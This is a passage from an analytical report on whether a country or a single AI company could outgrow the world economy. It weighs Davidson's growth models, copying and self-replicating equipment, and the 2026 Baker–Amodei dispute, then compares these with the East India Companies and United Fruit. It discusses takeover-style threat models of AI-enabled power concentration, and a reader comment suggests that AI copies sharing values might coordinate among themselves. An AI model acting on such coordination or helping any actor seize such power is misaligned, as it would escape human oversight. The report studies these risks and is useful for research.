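The result reverses if the other five trade freely with one another, because their growth then depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. Their combined economy of 75 units grows at 6.25% a year from the start, against the leader's 2.1%. After 15 years the leader's share has dropped from 25% to about 3%. Davidson therefore concludes that a country trying to outgrow the world alone must start with more than half of world output, in which case it could refuse to trade and still outgrow the rest.

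In this model, a country with more than half of GWP pulls away from the rest, but slowly at first. A country with 51% would have only about 52% twelve years later. The turning point is half only if both sides turn output into growth equally well. If each side has its own k, the leader pulls away when its share is above *k₂*/(*k₁* + *k₂*), where *k₁* is the leader's and *k₂* everyone else's. If the others turned output into growth only half as well, perhaps because they lacked the best AI, the leader would need only a third of GWP. If they did it twice as well, the leader would need two thirds. A fixed threshold of 50% could therefore give warning too late for a country far ahead in AI, and too early for one whose rivals were catching up.

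The United States and its allies already produce more than half of gross world product, as Davidson points out, but they don't act as a single entity.

### Whether the United States could reach half

Davidson argues that one country might pass the mark because Britain's share of world GDP increased eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States from about a quarter to about 70%. Eight times a quarter is 200%, so the comparison has to use output relative to the rest of the world. The United States now produces about a third as much as all other countries combined, and if that ratio rose eightfold, it would produce about 73% of the world total.

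The eightfold figure looks too high for the industrial revolution alone. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain produced about 3% of world output in 1700 and 9% in 1870, so its output relative to the rest of the world's rose about 3.2-fold. On his figures, an eightfold rise has to start around 1500, long before steam power. If the United States repeated the 3.2-fold rise, it would produce about 52% of world output, only just over half.

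Britain's rise was also slow. A 3.2-fold increase over 170 years means growing about 0.7% a year faster than everyone else. For the United States to reach half of world output in ten years, its output would have to grow 11.6% a year faster than the rest of the world's, or about 15% a year if the others grew at 3%. To get there in 20 years, it would have to grow nearly 9% a year, more than three times the growth that forecasters expect in 2027. China would need a bigger increase, about fivefold relative to the rest. Davidson thinks it might manage this if it led in AI, especially if building the most advanced systems took a huge amount of industry.

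Britain's example shows that a technological lead can multiply a country's share of world output, but not how large that share can get, because Britain never came near half. A lead in AI might do this faster than a lead in steam engines did. But AI's designs and instructions can cross a border in seconds, which should make it easier for others to catch up.

### Breaking off trade

A country with more than half of GWP would still depend on others. Making advanced chips, for example, takes many steps across several countries and requires lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Davidson considers a case in which a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with 60% of GWP before trade ended would still have 60% afterward, and could go on to outgrow the others.

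A leader that stopped trading with the rest of the world would keep the same share of world output only if both sides' output fell by the same proportion. If the leader's output fell to a third, from 60 units to 20, while the others' halved, from 40 to 20, the leader would lose its majority as soon as it stopped trading. The side that makes scarcer goods would lose less, and GDP doesn't show which side that is.

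Fast growth would make the losses easier to bear. An economy that doubled every year would recover from a fall to a third of its output in about 19 months, or in 11 days if it doubled every week. Davidson expects a leader would more likely reduce trade gradually, so that its output never fell, or threaten to cut off trade to negotiate terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

### Copying the leader's technology

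Davidson considers copying the most serious objection. Countries behind the frontier can copy discoveries that leading countries had to make themselves, which is partly how Japan and later China grew so quickly in the 20th century. AI seems easy to copy as well. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph showing that the model did better with more computing time per question, and he thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also train their own models on the answers of a model they rent, and they can take apart robots they buy.

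The leading country's own companies would probably help the countries copying it. In Davidson's example, American AI systems direct German workers in German factories to build better robots. Both sides gain because America would have plenty of AI labour, while most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are elsewhere. If several American companies compete for this business, the German firms might keep most of the profit. New factories and the robots they built would then start out spread across the world.

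National accounts would count those robots as German output, and Germany could still tax their production, even if an American company owned the factory. The American share of GWP could therefore stay near a quarter while American companies came to own much of what other countries produced. Davidson asks, but doesn't answer, whether those companies could eventually buy most of the world's physical capital or tell their AI not to help foreign firms copy their products.

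To stop the copying, the American government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies, accepting a temporary loss in order to impose larger losses on everyone else. Davidson doubts that a country which values free trade and has democratic friends would do this. He can imagine it happening if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to run the government and the economy, or if the United States and its allies acted together against authoritarian countries, as they already do to some extent by restricting exports of AI chips.

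A government can restrict access to AI. The Trump administration temporarily restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026. Britain has since started to assess how much losing access to the best American models would hurt it, according to a Financial Times report cited by Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* But a country trying to outgrow the rest of the world would have to keep its restrictions in place for years and apply them to robots and factories as well as models.

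Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 scenario, thinks copying would matter much less, because spying, reverse engineering and hiring a rival's staff all happen at human speed. If one country's AI made progress at 100 times the normal rate, its rivals would still need months to take apart a new product and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also become harder, since no human employees would know the secrets. On this view, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress.

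If copying a technology takes a year, a country that copies the leader is only about 3% poorer at today's growth rates. If the leader's economy doubled every month, the same delay would leave the follower's economy 4,096 times smaller. But if AI also made copying 100 times faster, the delay would shrink to under four days, and the follower would be only about 8% behind.

Davidson replied to Kokotajlo that AI should speed up copying as much as invention, since a copier does the same kind of work with more clues. Kokotajlo answered that this assumes both sides have similar AI, while he was imagining that only one country had superintelligence. Davidson conceded that a six-month lead could be a huge advantage during an explosion in AI software, perhaps equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast.

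Kokotajlo and Davidson still disagree about whether the leader in AI could turn its lead into factories in time. Once software progress levels off, followers will get AI about as good as the leader's, so the leader would have to build the factories before then. Kokotajlo expects it to do so within months, because he thinks progress in software and industry will overlap. Davidson doubts that physical capital would double so quickly, and adds that established companies such as ASML could demand a large part of the profits for their help. Neither has much evidence, since the fastest industrial growth in history took years to double a country's output.

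### The fear of being next

Countries that joined together to outgrow the rest would have reason to worry that some members would later outgrow the others. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output. Any 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could outgrow the other 25, and 14 of those 26 could outgrow the other 12. If everyone foresaw this, they might prefer a rule that nobody outgrows anybody.

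People do take such risks, though. Officers stage coups even though a coup makes the next one more likely. A bloc united by an ideology such as democracy might also trust its members not to split, and AI might give countries a way to make promises they couldn't break. A single country would have less to fear, since its government could stop half of its economy from leaving the other half behind. Davidson finds ideology and government power the most convincing of these replies. Government power is the stronger of the two, because allies with a shared ideology often quarrel about trade.

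### Resources beyond Earth

Davidson treats claiming unclaimed resources as a separate way to outgrow everyone else. These resources are mainly solar energy in space, but also include the high seas and patents. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, and he estimates that a country able to collect the rest could raise output about a billionfold, or about 30 doublings, if it didn't run out of raw materials.

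It is unclear whether collecting solar energy in space would raise the leader's share of gross world product (GWP). A country with 60% of GWP might collect only 60% of the new energy, which would leave its share unchanged, and its rivals would have strong reason to stop it from taking more. It could collect a larger share if being first gave it a lasting advantage, such as occupying the best orbits, or if it convinced the others that it would leave them alone. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to claim territory in space, but this may do little to limit who collects sunlight.

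Claiming resources in space could also make a temporary lead permanent. Technology presumably has limits, so a country that grew to 90% of world output by inventing things first would eventually run out of things to invent, and others would catch up. But if it had claimed 90% of the solar system's resources by then, others couldn't catch up just by copying its technology. A large share of output could therefore be dangerous even if it came from a temporary technological lead.

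### One company against everyone

Davidson thinks it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might gain one by being the first to automate its AI research, improving its models much faster than its rivals, and then using the lead to buy most of the world's AI chips. It could do this because investors would prefer it and its better software would get more out of each chip. It might also lobby for favourable rules or hack its competitors. It would have to keep this monopoly for months or years while fighting antitrust cases.

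The evidence from 2026 doesn't suggest that such a monopoly is close. Many businesses pay two AI providers, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only a minority of the world's AI computing in 2025. Some economists and competition lawyers think the cost of training makes the industry a natural monopoly, meaning one firm can supply the market more cheaply than several could. Salib (2026) disputes this in a law review essay, although the market for the best models has only about three companies. But today's competition is weaker evidence about what would happen after one company automated its research, because automation would be a new way to pull ahead.

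With a monopoly on advanced AI, the company would control nearly all the world's cognitive labor, adjusted for quality. To produce more than half of gross world product, it would also need machines and buildings to put that labor to use. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, and Davidson accepts that even buying $1 trillion a year wouldn't bring the company close to matching it. The company would have to build equipment that makes more equipment, and do so before a rival caught up.

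He supposes, generously, that the company first acquires $1 trillion of such equipment and then has nine months left. If the equipment doubles every month, it grows 2⁹-fold to $512 trillion and passes the rest of the world. Doubling every two months would give only about $23 trillion, which is not nearly enough.

The table shows how long it would take to reach $400 trillion with other doubling times and starting amounts.

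| Doubling time | From $100 billion | From $1 trillion | From $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12 months | 8.6 months | 6.3 months |
| 3 months | 3 years | 2.2 years | 1.6 years |
| 6 months | 6 years | 4.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 1 year | 12 years | 8.6 years | 6.3 years |

Davidson estimates that the doubling time soon after AI can do all human work would be about a year. At that speed, the company would need more than eight and a half years, or about nine if everyone else's capital grew by 3% a year. No lead in AI has lasted nearly that long. Each doubling of the first purchase would shorten the time needed by only one doubling time, or about a year.

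In a later, undated note, Davidson now thinks the analysis should assume the AI that would exist after a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems repeatedly improve their own software, instead of the first AI to match people. More capable AI could design equipment that multiplies faster, so he now considers the company's success more plausible. The note doesn't give a new doubling time. To grow from $1 trillion to more than $400 trillion within a year, the company would need to double its equipment about every six weeks.

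The calculation also assumes that a dollar always buys the same amount of equipment. Equipment that could copy itself every month would soon become very cheap, as AI output has. The company's equipment could then be more useful than everyone else's but still be worth far less than $400 trillion at market prices, so an analyst watching its balance sheet might notice the danger late.

A company can refuse any sale that would help others catch up, whereas a country's firms compete to sell technology abroad. Davidson therefore thinks copying would be less of a problem for a company than for a country. The company's home government would be a greater problem, since it would have strong national security reasons to step in once the company's industry could produce weapons.

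### Whether copies of one AI would cooperate better

Companies don't usually grow without limit, partly because large organisations are hard to run. Managers can't know everything their staff know, and departments pursue their own aims. The economist Ronald Coase explained in 1937 that a firm expands until organising one more task inside it costs as much as paying someone else to do it. If AI made it cheaper to organise work inside a firm, firms could become much larger.

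The blog post *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* says one country or company could outgrow the rest of the world because AI agents exchange information so quickly. But fast exchange would help every firm that used AI, including small ones. A reader comments below the post that copies of the same AI, or AIs from one developer, could probably coordinate better with one another than with AIs from rival companies. A copy could hand a job to another copy without checking whether the other had a different aim. Another reader replies that this coordination works whether the AIs obey their owner or share values that make them trust one another.

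Each additional copy of an AI system may make the others more useful. Korinek and Vipra found such network effects weak in the AI market of 2024, but the effects could become strong once a firm's agents mostly dealt with other firms' agents, since each firm would then have a reason to choose the provider the others used. The leading provider would then grow because it was already large, even if its model was no better.

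The discussion gives no evidence that copies of one model work together better than different AIs do, and the claim may be only partly true. Copies share blind spots, so a thousand of them checking one another's work could all miss the same mistake. Companies could also agree on common standards that let different AIs work together, as email lets people with different providers write to one another. If copies did have a large advantage, the argument that one company could outgrow the rest of the world would be considerably stronger, because it would remove one of the main reasons firms stop growing.

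### The dispute over a single private company

The idea of one dominant company became the subject of a public argument in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker discussed it on the *All-In* podcast. Baker, who runs Atreides Management, said several people he trusted had told him Amodei expected Anthropic might be "the only private company in the world at some point". Baker described a future in which only Anthropic and the American government decided who could use the most powerful AI.

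Anthropic denied it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?* quotes Sholto Douglas, who works there, calling the statement "completely false", and Kahn reported that Sasha de Marigny, its head of communications, called it "complete and utter nonsense". Baker thanked Douglas for the correction, but said that serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the story and found it believable because it matched Amodei's public messaging.

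Amodei replied on 15 August. The first part of his reply doesn't mention the alleged remark, but says AI is "*structurally*" a technology that tends to concentrate power. He attributes this to scaling laws, which *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) explains as the tendency of a model to perform better as its developer puts more resources into building it. He argues that publishing a model's weights would help only a little, because running the model still takes chips, and the leading AI companies own many of them. Kahn writes that Amodei distinguished this tendency to concentrate power from a prediction that only one or a few companies would exist. David Sacks, the podcast's co-host and formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, complained that Amodei hadn't addressed Baker's claim directly.

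The exchange is weak evidence about what Anthropic expects, because Baker was repeating what others had told him and he accepted the denial. Benzinga also reported that Anthropic expected $190 billion to $200 billion of revenue by 2028, or about 0.15% of today's gross world product. A company that expected to outgrow the world soon would presumably forecast more, though a forecast for investors would probably be cautious.

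Saying that a company would be the only private one is also a far stronger claim than saying it would outgrow everyone else. A company could produce 60% of world output while millions of other companies produced the rest. If governments stayed in charge, it could also own nearly every company without being allowed to run them as it liked.

Baker and Amodei disagreed mainly about the remedy. Baker thought leaving powerful AI to a few companies and governments was more dangerous than distributing it widely. Sacks accused Amodei of seeking regulation that only Anthropic could easily comply with. Amodei replied that he wanted rules that would slow the leading companies but not those catching up, such as stricter tests for the most advanced models.

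Such rules could make it harder for one company to outgrow the rest, because it would have less time to build its factories before a rival caught up. But a company trying to outgrow the rest might never release its best model. It could use the model privately to design robots, and a test required only before release wouldn't slow it.

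## State-like power and the chartered trading companies

Even a company that produced more than half of world output would have to obey the laws of the countries where it operated, unless it also had the kind of power that states hold. A few companies have gained that power while producing far less. The Dutch and English East India Companies, which their governments licensed around 1600 to trade with Asia, later ran armies, courts and tax offices, and the English company ended up governing most of India.

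### What makes power state-like

In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber argued that scholars can define a state only by its special means, physical force, and not by its aims. In Oregon State University's extract, he describes a state as a community that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a territory. In another extract, he adds that other people and institutions may use force only as far as the state permits. A security firm with armed guards is therefore not a small state, because the government that licensed its guns can withdraw the licence.

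Historians of the trading companies look at a wider range of government functions. Thomas Babington Macaulay, a politician who worked for the English company, thought it "strange, very strange" in 1833 that a society of traders should hold imperial functions (quoted in Stern, 2011). Stern finds it less strange, because he thinks the company had been a kind of government from early on. His book, *The Company-State*, covers its tax collection, public health measures, wars and colonies well before the mid-18th century. Phillips and Sharman's *Outsourcing Empire* applies the idea to other companies whose founding charters gave them powers of war, peace and rule.

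Together, Weber and these historians suggest five parts of state-like power:

- **Armed force.** The company can compel people by violence.
- **Taxation.** It can take money from people who have bought nothing from it.
- **Binding law.** It can make rules for people who never agreed to them, and punish those who break them.
- **Territory.** There is a place where its force and rules come before anyone else's.
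- **Recognition.** States make war, peace and treaties with it.

Size isn't on the list because a state can be tiny and a huge company can have none of the five. Walmart can't tax or jail people, though its annual sales are thousands of times larger than the economy of Tuvalu, a Pacific island state of about 10,000 people that can do both.

A company's market value has not always tracked its power to govern. Global Financial Data's *Four Centuries of Global Leadership* lists the company with the highest market value in each decade since 1602. The English East India Company ranks first in 1710, when it governed a few ports. The Bank of England, which governed no territory, ranks first in every decade from 1730 to 1860, a period that includes all of the East India Company's rule over Bengal.

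Wealth still helps, because a rich company can hire soldiers, but only if no government stops it.

### What the charters granted

The States General, the governing assembly of the Dutch Republic, founded the Dutch East India Company on 20 March 1602 and gave it a 21-year monopoly, according to JURIST's *Dutch East India Company established* (2010). The monopoly covered Dutch trade with Asia. The charter also allowed the company, which did not yet govern any territory, to build forts, keep soldiers, appoint judges and make treaties with Asian rulers in the States General's name.

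The English company started with fewer powers. Elizabeth I's charter of 31 December 1600 gave it a 15-year monopoly on English trade between the Cape of Good Hope and the Strait of Magellan. Unlicensed traders could lose their ships and cargo, half to the Crown and half to the company. The company could discipline its own members and staff, but the charter contained no provision for conquest.

Later kings gave the company its other state-like powers. According to Inkstick's *The Company and the State, Part I*, in 1661 it gained the right to raise its own ships and soldiers and to make war or peace. In 1669, for a rent of £10 a year, it received full sovereignty over the port and island of Bombay, which Charles II had acquired from Portugal in his wife's dowry. From 1677 it could mint its own money.

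By then the English company had at least a little of all five parts, though its recognition was uneven. Blumlo explains in *Review of Outsourcing Empire* that charters let company-states fight and negotiate only with non-Christian powers. The company could sign a treaty with an Indian prince but was a subject in London. Phillips and Sharman regard such companies as neither private firms nor arms of a state, because the companies date from before Europeans clearly separated public from private business.

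The English East India Company's chartered powers did not make it strong. In 1686 it went to war with the Mughal Empire, which ruled most of India, and lost. It had to pay a fine and ask the emperor Aurangzeb's pardon. It was also vulnerable at home. In the late 1690s its opponents got Parliament to set up a rival company, and the two merged in 1709, according to Reviews in History.

As the company won more wars, its managers and shareholders stopped treating their authority as a privilege lent by Crown and Parliament and began to claim it as their own right. Srivastava documents this change in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, using the records of 16,740 of their meetings between 1678 and 1795. Their claim eventually forced the British state to decide who was sovereign.

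### Forts, armies and the revenues of Bengal

The Dutch company used force almost from the start. In 1619 its governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, seized the Javanese port of Jayakarta and built Batavia, now Jakarta, as the company's Asian capital, with its own courts. Two years later he conquered the Banda Islands, then the world's only source of nutmeg. His troops killed, enslaved or drove out nearly all of the islands' roughly 15,000 people, and the company brought in enslaved workers to grow the nutmeg.

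By 1669 the Dutch company had 150 trading ships, 40 warships, 10,000 soldiers and 50,000 employees, according to Celebrity Net Worth's *What's The Most Valuable Company In History?* These numbers are widely repeated, but the site is a weak source and the employee count looks too high.

The English company still relied mainly on local rulers' permission. That changed in Bengal, India's richest province, after its ruler captured the company's base at Calcutta in 1756. The next year Robert Clive defeated him at Plassey with about 3,100 men, most of them Indian, against about 50,000. A Bengali commander, Mir Jafar, had secretly agreed to hold his troops back. Small forces with local allies had also toppled a much larger power in Mexico. The company made Mir Jafar the new ruler. It then replaced Bengal's rulers whenever that suited it, according to The History of London's *The East India Company*.

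The East India Company began to govern as well as trade in August 1765, when the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II, after another defeat, granted it the right to collect the revenues of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. Clive estimated for the directors that the grant would bring in 25 million rupees a year. After 6 million for soldiers and administration, 4.2 million for Bengal's nominal ruler and 2.6 million for the emperor, the company would keep 12.2 million rupees, or about £1.65 million. The actual surplus was smaller because the army kept growing.

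Until then, the company had mostly paid for Bengal's cloth with silver from Europe, but now it could use Bengal's taxes. A weaver might pay tax to the company and receive the same coins back for his cloth, which the company shipped to London and sold, so in effect Bengal was giving the cloth away. The company also used its power to keep out competitors and pay weavers as little as possible, and by the end of the century it handled up to 90% of Bengal's trade, according to The History of London.

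Bengal had about 30 million people when famine struck in 1769–70. A commonly cited estimate is that 10 million died, although some historians think the number was much lower. Warren Hastings, who took charge of Bengal in 1772, reported that the company had collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine. A company that relied on sales would have lost income as its customers died.

The table gives rounded figures for the company's growth.

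| Date | Soldiers | Annual income | Trading rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1757 | 3,100 at Plassey | Sales of about £2 million | Monopoly of British trade with Asia |
| 1763–65 | About 18,000 | Expected Bengal revenue of about £3.4 million, plus sales | The same |
| 1805–06 | More than 150,000 | Indian revenue of about £15 million, plus sales | Monopoly with some exceptions |
| About 1820 | More than 200,000 | Indian revenue of about £21 million, plus sales | Monopoly of the China trade only |
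| 1850s | Roughly 260,000 | Indian revenue of about £30 million | None |

The East India Company used taxes to pay soldiers, who conquered more land to tax. Its army grew more than eightfold between 1763 and 1806, and Indian taxpayers bore most of the cost.

### How much of world output the companies had

The Adam Smith Institute's *To correct an historical misapprehension about the Indian economy* notes that Angus Maddison is the usual source for output this far back. He estimated gross world product at about $371 billion in 1700 and $694 billion in 1820, in 1990 dollars. Over the same period, Britain's share rose from 2.9% to 5.2%, while India's fell from 24% to 16%. These figures are reconstructions from scattered evidence on population, wages and harvests, so they could be far off.

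Nobody calculated either company's value added, so an analyst can at best compare its sales with its home economy and multiply the ratio by that economy's share of GWP. Around 1700 the Dutch company sold perhaps 15 million to 20 million guilders of goods a year, equal to 6% to 8% of the Dutch national income of about 250 million guilders. The Netherlands produced about 1.1% of world output, so the company's sales were equal to 0.07% to 0.09% of GWP. Its value added must have been lower, since it bought many of the goods in Asia.

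In 1757, the year of Plassey, the English company's sales were £2 million, about 2% of a British economy worth roughly £100 million. Britain's share of GWP was between its shares in 1700 and 1820, so the company's sales were 0.06% to 0.10% of GWP.

The company's tax revenue in 1820 is harder to estimate as a share of GWP. Its £21 million was 6% of a British economy of about £350 million, or 0.3% of GWP. Alternatively, if the company's provinces produced three fifths of India's output, or about 10% of GWP, and the company took between 5% and 10% of that in tax, its revenue was 0.5% to 1% of GWP. The second estimate is higher because Maddison adjusted for India's low prices, which converting at an exchange rate doesn't do.

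| Company and date | What the figure counts | Estimated share of GWP |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch, about 1700 | Sales | 0.07–0.09% |
| English, 1757 | Sales | 0.06–0.10% |
| English, 1820 | Tax revenue | 0.3–1% |
| English, 1820 | Output of the territory it governed | About 10% |

The company therefore never collected much more than 1% of world output, but it governed territory that produced about a tenth. Before it conquered Bengal, its share was similar to that of Anthropic, whose annualised sales are 0.05% of world output. The similarity is weak evidence that Anthropic is dangerous, since hundreds of harmless companies are that size. But the conquest shows that a company can take over a country while it is still small by world standards.

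India's share of world output fell while the East India Company was extending its rule there, because output grew faster elsewhere. On Maddison's figures, India's output grew by about a fifth between 1700 and 1820, while the rest of the world's more than doubled. A falling share of GWP can therefore hide a company's growing power over the economy in question.

### Two popular claims

The publisher's blurb for an illustrated history by Anthony Farrington claims that the English East India Company came to control "half the world's trade". AM Digital's *East India Company*, which advertises an archive of the company's records, claims "over a quarter". Neither gives a date for its figure or shows how it was calculated.

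Both claims are almost certainly too high. The company's monopoly covered British trade with Asia, and Britain also traded with Europe, the Americas and Africa. If Britain carried on a third of all international trade in 1800, a generous assumption, and a fifth of that was with Asia, the company would have had about 7% of world trade even if it had handled all British trade with Asia. That trade usually grew faster than British trade as a whole, according to the economist Javier Cuenca-Esteban, but it would have had to grow enormously to reach half of world trade. The claim may originally have been about particular goods, such as tea or Indian cloth, where the company's share was much larger.

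The Dutch company is famous for once being worth trillions of today's dollars. Fisk, in *Dutch East India Company*, values it at 78 million guilders during the tulip mania of the 1630s, converts this to $7.9 trillion, and credits the figure to Alex Planes, a writer for the investment site The Motley Fool. Celebrity Net Worth converts the same sum to $7.4 trillion.

The valuation of the Dutch East India Company at 78 million guilders has the wrong date. Investors had put in 6.4 million guilders, so 78 million would mean a share price of about 1,200% of face value. The highest price paid in the 17th century was 566%, in July 1671, which values the company at 36 million guilders. At the end of the century the shares stood at about five times their face value, according to Hart Amsterdam's *The birth of the stock market*. They came close to 1,200% only in the stock market bubble of 1720.

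The conversion into dollars is much worse. It makes each guilder worth about $100,000, so a Dutch labourer paid 250 guilders a year would have earned $25 million. Maddison's estimate of world output in 1700 is roughly $930 billion in today's prices, so the company would have been worth more than eight years of world output.

Other methods give very different answers, but none comes near trillions of dollars. The company's market value in 1671 would have paid 144,000 labourers for a year, which is about $7 billion if a labourer now earns $50,000. It was also about 14% of Dutch national income, or 0.16% of world output, and 0.16% of world output today is about $200 billion. Using the 1720 peak roughly doubles both results. Both are based on market value, so they don't measure the company's output.

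### How the British state took control

The English company looked rich after 1765, and its shareholders voted themselves higher dividends. From 1767 it also paid the British government £400,000 a year. But it was spending heavily on its army and had too much unsold tea when a banking crisis hit London in 1772. It couldn't pay its bills and asked the government for help.

In 1773 Parliament lent the East India Company £1.4 million on conditions. It limited the company's dividends until the company repaid the loan. That year's Regulating Act also created a governor-general in Bengal, set up a Supreme Court in Calcutta with Crown-appointed judges, and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence about revenue and war. The company could depose the ruler of Bengal, but it had to accept these terms because it needed money and its head office was in London.

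In 1783 Charles James Fox, then a leading minister, tried to go further by proposing to put the company under commissioners named by Parliament. The company campaigned against the bill, George III let it be known that he opposed it, and the House of Lords voted it down. The king then dismissed the government, which the company had helped to defeat.

William Pitt's India Act of 1784 left the company's directors in place but put a government Board of Control over their political, military and tax decisions. It also declared wars of conquest in India contrary to British policy, but such wars continued. In 1788 the politician Edmund Burke opened the impeachment of Hastings, the former governor-general. Burke called the company "a state in the disguise of a merchant", as quoted in ProMarket. The Lords eventually acquitted Hastings.

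In 1813 Parliament opened the India trade to other British merchants, leaving the company its monopoly of tea and the China trade, and asserted the Crown's sovereignty over the company's territories. In 1833 Parliament ended the company's trading altogether, and from then on the company was only a government. Indian taxpayers funded a fixed dividend of 10.5% for its shareholders. Measured by commercial sales, its share of world output was now zero, although it ruled more people than ever.

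Company rule ended after many of the company's Indian soldiers in the north rebelled in 1857. The Government of India Act transferred its lands and armies to the Crown in 1858. Parliament dissolved what was left of the company in 1874, 101 years after first taking partial control of it.

The Dutch company ended for less political reasons. Its directors borrowed instead of issuing new shares, and by the end of the 18th century it couldn't service the debt, according to Global Financial Data. The Dutch state took over its debts and colonies.

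### Whether its share of output could have given warning

The English company would not have reached any of the thresholds now proposed for AI companies before it won Bengal. The surplus Clive expected from Bengal was between 0.05% and 0.09% of world output, estimated by the same method as the company's 1757 sales. The Windfall Clause's lowest bracket starts at profits of 0.1% of world output. Adjusting for India's low prices might raise the surplus just above that level, but the company had won Bengal by then. It might never have reached a threshold of 1%, and it certainly would not have reached one of 50%.

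A lower threshold wouldn't have worked. A threshold that included the East India Company before Plassey would have to be below about 0.1% of GWP in sales, or $128 billion today, and would also include dozens of ordinary retailers, oil companies and carmakers.

A national measure is more promising than a global one, because the East India Company's threat was to Bengal. But the company's 90% share of Bengal's trade dates from the end of the eighteenth century, decades after the conquest, and was largely a result of it. An official in Bengal who watched only the company's trade would probably have noticed the threat too late.

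Testing for the five parts of state-like power would have given much earlier warning. The English company could raise soldiers and make war in 1661, 96 years before Plassey, and held territory in its own right by 1669. The test would also have raised false alarms, because some company-states failed while others succeeded, a difference Phillips and Sharman set out to explain. The Dutch West India Company had powers much like those of its eastern counterpart, but it lost its colony in Brazil and went bankrupt in 1674. Powers to fight and rule are therefore a reason to look closely at a company, but they don't show that it will succeed.

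In Bengal, the danger the East India Company posed also depended on how weak the local rulers were, whether their commanders would change sides, and whether winning one war would bring in enough money to fight the next. An analyst could have compared the company's soldiers and revenue with those of neighbouring states, as diplomats did when assessing rival powers.

### The five parts and today's AI developers

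The table compares the English company with the leading AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Part | English company, 1677 | English company, 1806 | Leading AI developers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed force | Garrisons and armed ships | More than 150,000 soldiers | None of their own, though some supply armed forces |
| Taxation | Customs and local dues in its ports | Land tax across much of India | None |
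| Binding law | Courts in its settlements | Courts for tens of millions of people | Terms of use that customers accept |
| Territory | Bombay and a few forts | Bengal and much of southern India | None, since data centres are subject to local law |
| Recognition | Agreements with Asian rulers | Treaties with Indian states | Contracts with governments |

SpaceXAI comes closest to having armed force, through its parent company. SpaceX combined with Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026, and its Starshield programme sells satellite and communications services to governments and defence customers, according to Multiples.vc's *Largest Public Comps*. Its Starlink satellites provide internet access in roughly 160 countries. In 2022, by his own account, Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Withholding the service affected the war, but Musk had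 no soldiers he could order to fight.

Taxation is harder to rule out. If a business couldn't operate without one company's model, a price rise would feel much like a tax. If the business refused to pay, though, the provider could only stop serving it, not seize its property as a tax collector could. In 2026 most customers can also switch to a rival.

Terms of use are a weak kind of law for the same reason. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Anthropic's limits bound the department only while it used Claude, but the government could bar its contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work without their agreement.

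A government can also enforce the law within hours against the employees, offices and bank accounts of an AI company based in San Francisco. The English company's officials had more freedom because letters between London and Calcutta took around six months each way, so they could start and finish a war before anyone at home objected.

The test could miss an AI company that used force on a state's behalf. Suppose a government hired one to run its police drones, tax assessments and border controls. The state would formally keep all five powers, but it might be unable to exercise them if the company refused to cooperate. The trading companies' power also began with delegation. Governments wanted trade and territory without paying for conquest, and the English company's managers came to regard the authority as their own. Anyone applying the test to an AI contractor would need to ask how soon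 the government could do the work without it.

### Writers who use the comparison

*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* names the East India Company, Genghis Khan and Napoleon as powers that tried and failed to dominate the world. It argues that such powers usually succeed while they move faster than their opponents can coordinate, and fail when their expansion slows and their opponents have time to unite. An actor reaches "escape velocity" if its power becomes self-sustaining before others can recognise the threat and respond.

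On this view, AI could succeed where the earlier conquerors failed, because a company might go from ordinary size to tens of trillions of dollars in revenue in less than four years. The post cites Amodei's expectation of revenue of around a trillion dollars within one to two years. To reach a trillion, Anthropic would need to grow about 15-fold from its third-quarter rate, which would take seven quarters if it kept growing by 47% a quarter. Its sales would then be about 0.8% of today's GWP. Growth has already slowed once, and the post predates the third-quarter figures.

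The East India Company fits the argument poorly. Around 1780, Mysore, Hyderabad and the Marathas, three of India's strongest powers, formed an alliance to fight it, but the company survived by making peace with its opponents separately. Britain, which had chartered the company, eventually took its power over 85 years through loans, laws and oversight, without defeating it in battle.

That history gives more reason to expect a company's own government to restrain it than to expect rival companies or foreign states to do so. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* suggests tracking a company's growth in recurring revenue and each country's share of AI computing. Neither measure would show whether a company's own government could still overrule it. Parliament could overrule the East India Company partly because the company depended on it for money, ships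 and its charter, and partly because the company's army was made up of people, who could rebel and whose rebellion ended company rule. A company with an army of obedient machines would not face such a rebellion.

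## Firms that dominated national economies

The English East India Company had an army, but most later companies that dominated a country's economy did not, so they had to get what they wanted from a government, their own or a foreign one. United Fruit, an American company that grew and shipped bananas, produced about a tenth of Honduras's output in the early 1950s. The same share of the American economy today would be more than $3 trillion a year.

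### United Fruit

The most detailed figures come from *The United Fruit Company in Latin America* (May and Plaza, 1958). The company gave May and Plaza full access to its accounts, and Galo Plaza had been president of Ecuador, where it also operated, so their praise for it should be read with some caution, but their arithmetic is careful. Between 1951 and 1955 the company left an average of $35 million a year in Honduras after paying dividends abroad, almost a sixth of national production. That sum includes supplies it bought from others. Counting only value added, the share was about a tenth.

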